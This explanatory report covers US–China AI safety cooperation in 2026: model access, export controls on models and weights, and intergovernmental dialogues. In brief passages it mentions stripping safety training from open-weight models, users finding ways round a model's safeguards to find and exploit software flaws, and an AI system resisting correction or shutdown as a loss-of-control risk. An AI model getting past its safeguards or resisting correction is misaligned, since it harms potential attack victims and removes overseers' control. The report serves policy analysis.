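# US–China AI safety cooperation when neither side shares its models

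## What does safety cooperation mean between two countries that withhold their AI models?

AI safety research is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm, through accident or misuse, and how to prevent it. The United States and China build most of the world's leading systems, so much of the hope for managing the dangers depends on researchers and officials in the two countries working together. They already do to some extent. But both governments also regard AI as a strategic technology, and American and Chinese rules, along with AI companies' policies, increasingly keep each country's researchers from using the other's most capable models. This makes cooperation harder, because safety researchers usually begin by testing a model. If they cannot test each other's models, they have to find another basis for working together or rely on what each side has released publicly.

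### What a researcher can do with a model

An AI model is, in practice, a large file of numbers called *model weights*, which the developer produces by training the model on enormous quantities of text and other data. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it. Some developers keep the weights private and sell *API access*, which lets customers use the model over the internet without receiving the weights. Others publish an *open-weight model*, whose weights anyone can download. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable at a given time, whether its weights are private or open.

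A researcher with no access to a model can still read the developer's published papers and test reports. The researcher can criticise the methods or repeat them on a different model, but has to take the developer's results on trust.

API access lets the researcher run *evaluations*, structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. These can test whether the model refuses to help design a weapon, whether rewording the request gets around the refusal, and how far the model gets in a simulated cyberattack. But the researcher sees only the answers, and often can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter the developer placed in front of it. The developer can also log the questions, change the model between tests, or close the account.

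Developers sometimes give trusted testers more access to their models than the public gets. Many of these testers work at *AI safety institutes*, government-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with closed American models, which the testers ran with the outer safeguards switched off so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. Because of the way Kimi K3 was hosted, the testers ran only a selection of their tests on it, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability came from a single set of 41 tasks. That estimate had a wider margin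 of error than the estimate for any other model in the comparison.

Having the weights removes most of these limits. A researcher can run the model on private machines, repeat an experiment exactly a year later, examine the model's internal activity, and train it further to see how easily its safety training can be removed. This is often easy, which is the main worry about open-weight release. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, CAISI pointed out that users who host such a model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist prompts designed to defeat them. A developer also can't recall the weights once thousands of people have copied them.

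A model's weights don't include the training data, the training code or the records of the training run. Even with the weights, a developer's statement about how it made a model is much harder to check than a statement about what the model does.

### Coordination, collaboration and the three tracks

Writers on this subject use "cooperation" for anything from a joint laboratory to a communiqué. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) distinguishes two kinds of cooperation. In *coordination*, the parties acknowledge a shared view, or agree on common goals and then pursue them separately and in parallel. *Collaboration* means doing the work jointly.

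The best-known US–China agreement on AI is coordination in this sense. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each country is responsible for keeping that promise within its own chain of command, and neither shows the other anything. The British and American tests of Kimi K3 were collaboration, because two institutes ran one evaluation and published one set of results.

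Two teams can collaborate without handing anything over by jointly writing a test that each then runs at home on its own models. Coordination can still require access to models, since two governments might agree on a common safety limit but refuse to rely on it until each can inspect the other's compliance.

Diplomats also classify talks by who takes part. *Track 1* talks are between governments, such as the May 2024 meeting on AI between American and Chinese officials in Geneva. *Track 1.5* talks mix officials with private experts. *Track 2* talks involve only private experts. The usual example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists from China, the United States and other countries. The labels are used loosely. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes Track 2 as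 unofficial dialogue between non-state actors, but includes Henry Kissinger's 2023 conversations with Xi, who was a sitting head of state.

American and Chinese scientists can write papers together without diplomatic talks, and they cooperate far more than their governments do. Bucknall and colleagues report that researchers from the two countries collaborate more than those from any other pair of countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers and has remained so since, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

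### Why rivals would cooperate at all

Some harms cross borders regardless of relations between governments. A criminal group can use a model built in one country to attack a hospital in the other, and a model that escapes its developer's control may not stay in the country where it was built. There is precedent for joint action against this sort of misuse. Bucknall and colleagues cite agreements between the United States and China to fight money laundering through cryptocurrency.

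Other risks stay high unless both countries act. If companies in one country take an expensive precaution and companies in the other skip it, everyone remains exposed to the risk, and the careful side has also borne the expense. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, concludes that neither country can fully address the risks of AI alone. *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a China Focus student prize essay, goes further, arguing that neither government benefits from a catastrophic AI failure on the other's soil. This seems right for failures that spread, but some officials might welcome a contained accident that set a rival's laboratory back by a year. The argument for cooperation therefore depends partly on how far one expects accidents to spread.

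The two countries may also misread each other, because a government that cannot see what its rival is doing tends to assume the worst and may act on that assumption. The standard remedy is to let each side see a limited, agreed amount, as the Open Skies Treaty did for countries that did not trust each other. President Eisenhower proposed the idea to the Soviet Union in 1955, but the treaty was signed only in 1992, just after the Cold War ended. It let members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. The rules fixed in advance which sensors a plane could carry and how sharp their pictures could be. The observed country could inspect the aircraft before the flight or insist on supplying its own. Each side learned enough to rule out some of its fears about troop movements, while the observed country knew exactly how much it was revealing. The United States left the treaty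 in 2020 and Russia left in 2021.

AI creates many opportunities for countries to misread each other. If an AI agent broke into a foreign power grid because of a fault or a careless instruction, the victims would have trouble telling this from a deliberate attack by a state. In September 2026, the two governments agreed on a channel for warnings about serious AI incidents, which addresses roughly this problem.

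### The dangers under discussion

Four dangers dominate the conversation between the two countries.

- **Cyberattacks:** AI agents can increasingly carry out break-ins that used to require skilled people, and in UK AISI and CAISI's tests Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, one without active defenders, in one of ten attempts.
- **Biological weapons:** a model could give someone with little training the expert help needed to make or spread a dangerous pathogen.
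- **Loss of human control:** an AI system could pursue ends that its developers never intended and resist their attempts to correct it or shut it down.
- **Military escalation:** AI in weapons and command systems could push a crisis along faster than leaders can understand it, with nuclear weapons as the worst case.

On paper, the two countries largely share these worries. Both signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that misuse of AI and loss of control over it could cause catastrophic harm. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents, reading each in its original language, and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. But they collected the documents in April 2024, and the Trump administration has since rescinded one of the most important American ones, a Biden executive order. It has also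 avoided the word "safety". Even so, in November 2025 Werbach thought the safety of frontier models was the one area for cooperation that had survived the change of president.

Werbach cautions that many dangerous uses of AI have military or intelligence value, and that neither government is likely to give up its own ability to use them. This applies most to cyberattacks. The two countries' shared interest is therefore strongest in preventing accidents and misuse by criminals and terrorists, and much weaker in anything that would restrain the two states themselves.

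### Who withholds what in late 2026

American developers withhold their leading models more than Chinese developers do. The leading American models are mostly closed, meaning that their developers sell API access but keep the weights. The leading Chinese models are mostly open-weight and some months behind. However, American companies do publish the weights of weaker models, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max of September 2025 as available only through an API. Chinese developers may also briefly delay publishing a model's weights. Moonshot began selling API access to Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, on 23 October 2026 and released the weights on 4 November.

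*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open-weight model from any country. It measures how far behind a model is by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, with a score of 337 against 368 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. So an American researcher who wants the strongest model that anyone can download and inspect will currently choose a Chinese one.

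Other estimates put the gap somewhat wider. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by four months on average since January 2026. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, in April and placed it about eight months behind. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), UK AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in cyber skills for recent open models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The estimates differ partly because the testers used different tasks and looked at different models at different times. They range from three to eight months, and the more recent figures are towards the lower end.

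Some sources give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound trivial. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from Chinese state media, put it at around 3 percent in October. This is consistent with the figures in months. Epoch AI's average lag of four months corresponds to 8 points on a scale where OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150, or about 5 percent. The frontier moves so fast that a gap of this size amounts to a generation of models, roughly the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

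All these comparisons cover only models that companies have released. Laboratories in both countries may have stronger models in-house, which the other side's researchers have the least chance of examining.

Cooperation therefore starts from an unequal position. Americans can download China's best published models and study them however they like, but Chinese researchers cannot do the same with the best American ones. This difference would barely affect some joint efforts, since passing a warning over a hotline requires no model at all. Others look impossible without deep access. Searching the inside of a model for signs of deception, for example, requires its weights or something close to them. Most proposals for US–China work on AI safety lie between these two cases, and it helps to establish whether each one needs access to the other side's models before judging whether it is wise.

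## What may American and Chinese researchers and companies legally share?

Neither country has a general ban on AI safety work with the other's researchers. Both have *export controls*, which forbid or license the transfer of goods, software or technical knowledge to foreigners. These rules hardly restrict published research. The difficulties begin with unpublished material and grow as the material gets closer to the model itself. In 2026 both governments extended their controls towards models. The United States did so for 18 days in June, through a letter to one company, and China has been doing so since October, through a draft list. But AI companies, rather than either government, set many of the limits researchers run into.

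### What American export law leaves free

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the main American rules, the Export Administration Regulations. These cover goods, software and "technology". According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, the statute defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of an item. A chip blueprint is technology in this sense, and so is an engineer's explanation of it over the telephone.

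Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the purpose. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled items. Software and technology that aren't on it can usually go to China without a licence, and most of what AI safety researchers write is probably not on it.

The main exception is that an exporter needs a licence to send even ordinary items to an organisation on BIS's Entity List, which includes some obvious partners for safety work. BIS added Zhipu (now Z.ai), the company behind GLM-5.2, in January 2025. Two months later it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had co-hosted a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in 2024.

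The regulations also apply inside the United States. A *deemed export* is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil, which the law treats as an export to that person's country. If a professor in Boston shows controlled source code to a Chinese doctoral student, the professor has exported it to China. Permanent residents are exempt, so the rule can treat members of the same research group differently depending on their immigration status. The rule covers only controlled technology, which most university AI groups rarely handle.

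The regulations don't cover published information, whoever receives it. Information counts as published once anyone can get it without restriction, for instance in a journal, at an open conference or on a website. Authors can also send an unpublished manuscript to foreign co-authors and reviewers if they intend to publish it. So an American may write a paper with a colleague at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, but would need a licence to send that colleague private software.

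A related exclusion covers *fundamental research*, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish, and on which the researchers have accepted no secrecy restrictions. The results are excluded even before publication if the researchers intend to publish them. The principle dates to a directive President Reagan signed in 1985, under which the government was to classify the research it wanted to protect and leave the rest unrestricted.

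This exclusion doesn't cover everything that AI safety work involves. It applies to a project's results, not its inputs, so if a company lends a university its private model weights, the exclusion doesn't cover the weights even if the university plans to publish a paper. A test of dangerous capabilities also loses much of its value once the questions are public, because developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident. Evaluators therefore keep some questions secret, and material that nobody intends to publish isn't fundamental research in the legal sense, even in an academic setting.

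Secret test questions would usually still not need a licence, because nothing on the control list describes them. The exceptions are in the areas safety researchers most want to test. Expert answers to questions about producing a dangerous pathogen may be controlled technology, and since 2022 BIS has controlled certain software and know-how for building tools that break into computers.

### American controls on models

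No American export rule singled out model weights until January 2025, when the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days. The rule covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. An exporter would have needed a licence to send such weights to China, and BIS would normally have refused it. Open-weight models were exempt.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Its reason, quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, was that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". The announcement did not itself rescind the rule, and more than a year later Mayer Brown still described the government's position as a policy of non-enforcement. In practice nobody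 has had to comply with the weights control, but a cautious university lawyer might hesitate to treat it as rescinded.

For a year after this, the Trump administration took pride in leaving American models alone. Then, on 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter about its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Commerce uses such letters to tell a company privately that particular exports need a licence. According to Just Security, it has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and they often precede public rules. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreigner, whereas those earlier letters concerned specific buyers.

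According to Mayer Brown, Anthropic needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer the two models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said the order applied to foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

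It is not entirely clear whether the order covered permanent residents. Mayer Brown used the term "foreign person", which normally excludes them in export law, while Fortune (2026) and other outlets wrote "any foreign national". Either way, the order affected many laboratory staff. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) wrote that as many as 70 percent of technical staff at leading laboratories were foreign-born, and argued that the ban locked most of these engineers out of their own models. That is somewhat overstated, since many foreign-born engineers are American citizens. But anyone at Anthropic on a work visa who studied the safety of Mythos 5 would have lost access to the model.

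Lutnick's stated concern was that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) relays this from Reuters, which obtained the letter. Mayer Brown traces the concern to another American company, which told officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Without those safeguards, a user could have the models find unknown software flaws and write working attacks on them. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them.

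Mayer Brown regards two parts of the letter as legally new. BIS treated the model itself as a controlled item, whereas the Diffusion Rule had covered only weights. It also treated API access as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies relied on those opinions, which were still on BIS's website in June. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. This suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS did not already have that power. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) likewise described the letter as stretching the law to cover "the mere usage" of a model.

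This claim matters a great deal for safety cooperation because outside testers need at least API access, and Americans had assumed they could give it to foreign colleagues without considering export law.

Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's foreign employees, from the controls on Mythos 5, but left the controls on Fable 5 in place. On 30 June, Commerce withdrew the controls on both models. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the withdrawal letter as ending the licence requirement for exports, re-exports and transfers, "including deemed export or deemed reexport".

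No part of the June order remains in force, but Commerce hasn't disavowed the reasoning behind it. Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to the announcement reproduced in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions after Anthropic works with government*. He didn't concede that BIS had lacked the authority to issue the order, and presumably BIS could still send another company a similar letter. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the withdrawal may mean that no court ever decides whether BIS had that authority.

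The government has other ways to get similar results. An executive order of 2 June set up voluntary cooperation with AI companies before they release new models. Later that month, at the government's request, another developer, which Graylin and Rosenwasser identify as OpenAI, limited a new model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Law firms have told companies to prepare for more restrictions. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 Following U.S. Export Control Directive* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. No rule in force specifically forbids giving a laboratory in Shanghai access to a model, but a company lawyer asked to approve it has good reasons to refuse.

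The United States also restricts China's access to the most advanced AI chips. Most safety evaluations use little computing power, so these controls barely affect them, but they could hinder a joint project that involves training models for an experiment. The future of the controls is unsettled. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of 2 December, describes American technology controls as caught between bargaining with China and robust enforcement, and predicts a compromise.

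### What companies refuse on their own

American companies had closed their models to Chinese users well before the June order. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024. Anthropic doesn't offer its models there either, and in September 2025 it extended its ban to companies more than half owned by a Chinese parent, wherever they operate. The bans apply whatever the user's purpose, so a university group in Beijing that wants to test whether a model refuses to help with bioweapons is blocked along with a commercial rival that wants to copy it.

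Some Chinese users get access anyway, through resellers or VPNs that hide their location. This is of little use to a safety researcher, because findings that depend on breaking the developer's terms are awkward to publish, and the developer could close the account halfway through the study.

Companies are even more selective about who gets access to their most dangerous models. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. No Chinese institution takes part, and Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos.

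These exclusions harm safety as well as Chinese institutions. Chinese banks and hospitals run much of the same software as American ones, but they have to wait for repairs that Glasswing's members can begin immediately. However, a model that finds flaws for defenders will also find them for attackers, and Anthropic would have had no reliable way to tell whether a Chinese institution, or the government above it, intended to use the model for defense or attack. Glasswing started two months before the June order, so the order can't have determined its membership. Repealing export rules would therefore not by itself give Chinese researchers access to Mythos.

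Chinese companies have been much more open, but this may change. In July, Chinese authorities and companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai discussed limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to the Reuters report *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026).

### Announcement No. 48

China controls technology exports mainly through a catalogue. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translates Chinese policy documents, the catalogue lists technologies that may not be exported at all and a much longer set of restricted ones that need an export licence. The government tends to add technologies in which China has become strong. It added battery manufacturing in July 2025, which CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* read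 as a sign of China's confidence that it led the world in the field.

On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48. It contains a draft revision of the catalogue, which has no legal force until the ministries adopt it. The announcement also imposes a duty to register certain exports, and that duty took effect the same day.

The draft catalogue published by China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) adds 40 technologies. Of these, 23 concern AI, under large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The ministries exclude anything already in the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar means. They took comments until 15 November and do not seem to have published a final catalogue by early December.

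The registration duty covers the same technologies and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. Before exporting one of them, a company or institution must register on a ministry website. It gives details of itself and the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected value of the deal. Exports already under way count too. The announcement lists four situations that trigger the duty:

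- transferring ownership of a technology abroad, for example by assigning a patent;
- licensing a technology in China for use abroad;
- a change of control that puts a technology's Chinese owner in foreign hands;
- any other case in which the ministry asks for registration.

The announcement requires exporters to register a deal, not to obtain a licence. It does not mention waiting for approval, although the ministry could presumably object once it knew about the deal. Exporters have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

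The four situations describe business deals because of the recent case of Manus, a Chinese start-up known for its AI agent. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025 and agreed in December to sell itself to Meta for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. The Chinese government investigated, prohibited the purchase in April 2026 and ordered the parties to undo it. Rong Zhihui (荣智慧, 2026) sees this case as an important push towards the new controls in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the magazine 南风窗. A scientist who emails unpublished code to an American colleague isn't selling a company, but if their institutions sign an agreement letting the American side use the code, that looks much like licensing a technology for use abroad.

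Rong also sets out the thresholds in the draft. The core technology of a large model would be restricted if the model meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights;
- its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

Caixin (财新网) also reports the 2-trillion-parameter threshold in *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). The first threshold uses the same number as the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule. The third is odder, because a model could cross it, or drop back below it, when a foreign company releases a new model. It is also unclear whose ranking would count.

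By Rong's count, Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion, but Rong places it in the top ten. Most of these models already have public weights, so the draft would do little to stop foreigners from studying them. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so the draft would still restrict access to it.

A model can also be subject to controls because of its training data. A model trained on what Chinese law calls "important data" would be restricted, and one trained on "core data", a narrower category tied to national security, could not leave China at all. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, reports a similar ban on AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence and core government functions.

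Two of the cyber items come close to safety research. The draft would prohibit the export of technology for using AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict AI-assisted technology for finding software vulnerabilities. To assess how dangerous a model is to computer networks, researchers have to find out whether it can do these things.

A ministry spokesperson explained the exclusions on the day of the announcement, in answers reported by CCTV News (央视新闻, 2026) in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*. The spokesperson said companies may continue to offer restricted models to foreigners through APIs, apps and websites, because the model itself stays in China. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export, though a company that uses its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence. The spokesperson's assurance about APIs did not cover prohibited models.

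The draft would also allow automatic licences for future open-source releases, work on international standards, and joint research and development that uses overseas resources. A joint safety project could plausibly fall into the last category, depending on how officials interpret the wording. The spokesperson said that automatic licences are issued practically on application. Officials can still tighten them, however. The spokesperson also said that China supports dialogue with other countries on the risk of losing control of AI.

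American law can restrict sharing technology with a foreign national even when both people are in the same building in California, whereas the Chinese catalogue, by the spokesperson's account, applies when restricted technology leaves China. However, China has other export-control lists for items with both civilian and military uses, and its Export Control Law can apply when a Chinese citizen supplies such an item to a foreigner inside China.

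### Limits on people

A researcher who can legally share a result may still be unable to travel to discuss it. Since 2020, a presidential proclamation has barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States if they have ties to institutions that support what the US government calls China's "military-civil fusion" strategy. Policy on other Chinese students has shifted. In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would aggressively revoke their visas, including those of students in critical fields. By August, President Trump was talking about admitting 600,000 Chinese students.

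Federal research funding in the US also carries conditions. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars people who take part in certain foreign talent-recruitment programmes from federally funded research projects. The Defense Department also keeps the "1286 list", named after a section of a 2018 law, of foreign institutions that it considers risky research partners. *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a weekly bulletin from Shenzhen's trade promotion centre (深圳市商务发展促进中心), reported in August that the department had told 30 universities to audit all their work involving institutions on the list. An audit does not prohibit joint projects, but it gives university administrators a reason to discourage new ones.

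Scientific organisations sometimes restrict collaboration more than the law requires. In May 2019, after the US Commerce Department added the telecoms company Huawei to its Entity List, the engineering society IEEE, which runs many journals and conferences, told its editors to stop using Huawei employees as peer reviewers. Chinese scientists protested, and IEEE lifted the restriction within days, after the department clarified the rules. The regulations let authors send manuscripts to foreign reviewers, so the restriction was probably never necessary.

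Staff at Chinese state universities generally need their employer's approval to go abroad for work. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. Because this was advice rather than a published rule, it is hard to know whom it covers or whether it still applies. It would most affect senior people at the leading laboratories, who know the most about how their companies handle safety.

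### A worked example

Suppose an American university and a Chinese one want to test whether AI models can help with cyberattacks and bioweapons. Neither is on a restricted list or has military ties. The table shows how the rules of December 2026 would apply to six things they might exchange, treating the Chinese draft as final. "Free" means the sender needs no licence.

| Material | Sending it from the US to China | Sending it from China to the US |
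|---|---|---|
| Published paper | Free | Free |
| Unpublished test questions | Usually free; a licence may be necessary if the answers contain controlled know-how | Probably free; unclear for questions about finding software flaws |
| Evaluation code | Free if public and usually free if not; some attack tools need a licence | Free if public; the draft would license some agent and flaw-finding technology and bar malware generators |
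| Summary scores | Free | Free in most cases |
| Internal activations | Free if already public; unclear for a closed model | Free if already public; unclear for a closed model above the thresholds |
| Model weights | Free if public; unclear for a closed model | Free if public; the draft would license closed models above the thresholds and bar those trained on core data |

The Chinese draft could cover some evaluation code. Researchers testing a model as an agent write software that lets it plan, call tools and work alongside copies of itself. Rong reports that the draft would restrict agent technology that plans over at least 20 steps, coordinates at least 60 agents or handles at least 200 outside tools, if it also performs well enough. A serious testing system could reach one of these thresholds. Releasing the code publicly would need only an automatic licence, so a Chinese team might find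 it easier to publish the code than to send it privately to one American colleague.

A recipient can learn almost nothing about how to build a model from a summary score, such as the share of test attacks the model completed. Either side's export rules seem unlikely to cover such a score. A Chinese team may still hesitate to send scores for an unreleased model with serious cyber abilities, because China's counter-espionage law, which the legislature widened in 2023, covers data related to national security without closely defining which data that includes.

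Neither the American regulations nor the reported Chinese criteria specifically mention activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a text. A small sample from one experiment looks like ordinary research data, but a very large collection might help someone build a copy of the model. An official could reasonably call a large enough collection technology "necessary" for development, though nobody has said how large that is.

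The legal position is simple for published weights but strange for closed American ones. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of a model once its weights are public. The government does not enforce the only rule written for closed weights, yet BIS claimed in June that it could control even the use of a model, and it would surely claim the same power over the weights. A sensible university would ask BIS before sending closed weights to China, and leading American companies are unlikely to supply them.

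The project could remove much of the legal doubt by publishing its material before exchanging it, since both countries allow public information to be shared freely. This would work for the scores and most of the code. But publishing the secret test questions would spoil them, and publishing working attack tools or pathogen methods would create the danger that the researchers set out to measure.

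## What have the two governments agreed to discuss and report?

Export rules restrict researchers and companies far more than the governments that write them, so officials in Washington and Beijing could authorise themselves to swap test results or warn each other about a dangerous model. So far they have agreed to little. In 2024 the two presidents agreed on a sentence about nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 their governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up an *incident channel* for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Both sides have confirmed these agreements, but only one side has confirmed much of what else the press calls US–China agreement on AI.

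### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed at a summit in California in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. Officials met in Geneva for one day, on 14 May 2024. Two technology specialists, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, led the American side. Yang Tao, who led the Chinese side, was instead a diplomat who managed relations with the United States as head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania.

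Both governments afterwards called the exchange constructive. The Americans stressed that they had raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese stressed that they had objected to American restrictions on Chinese technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was president.

Six months later, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments confirmed the agreement. It is still the two countries' clearest joint statement on military AI, but it doesn't cover conventional weapons or stop either government from using AI to analyse the radar data or write the intelligence summary on which a president bases that decision.

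### Beijing, New York and Washington, 2026

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on President Trump's May 2026 visit to Beijing covers aircraft, soybeans, beef, rare earths and two new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), published in July, reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to launch government talks on AI. But Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the leaders discussed the idea in May and did not formalise it. The most likely explanation is that they agreed in principle and left the details to their officials.

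Those officials were trade negotiators. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice-premier for the economy, He Lifeng, at the headquarters of JPMorgan Chase in New York. They discussed AI among other subjects, which China confirmed. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) carried the official description of the consultations as candid, in-depth and constructive, and the Commerce Ministry called the AI part a first dialogue, apparently not counting Geneva. Only Bessent announced that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how it would work.

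The timing was awkward. On 8 September, three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, had accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" of *distillation* (training a model on another model's outputs). The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. China called the charge groundless. On the morning of 24 September, when Xi was already in the United States, Trump said he expected no moves towards guardrails on AI. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes him as wanting to leave the subject "exactly where it is", which he said was also China's position.

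A day later the two governments had an agreement. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares their official texts, which are nearly identical. Both governments said they would hold a dialogue to exchange views on the "risks and benefits" of AI and had agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, while China said it would be in November.

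The other difference is the name. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Most researchers use "superintelligence" only for hypothetical systems far more capable than people, so the American name makes the dialogue sound more exotic than it is. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term, but China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used "AI" throughout *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

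Item seven of the ministry's eight-item list covers both the dialogue and the channel. Below the list, the ministry added that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. If a military AI system caused an incident, officers might well communicate under that memorandum instead of through the new channel. Neither government has explained how the two arrangements would work together.

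China wants the United Nations to remain the main channel for governing AI globally, with its dialogue with the United States as one of several others, according to foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun. He was answering a reporter who asked on 28 September whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

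### Shenzhen and the "minimum guardrails"

On 10 November, Bessent said the next summit would advance the dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. This went further than the September texts, in which China had agreed only to exchange views.

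Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump calls for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. These are separate remarks, and the account reports no agreement on AI.

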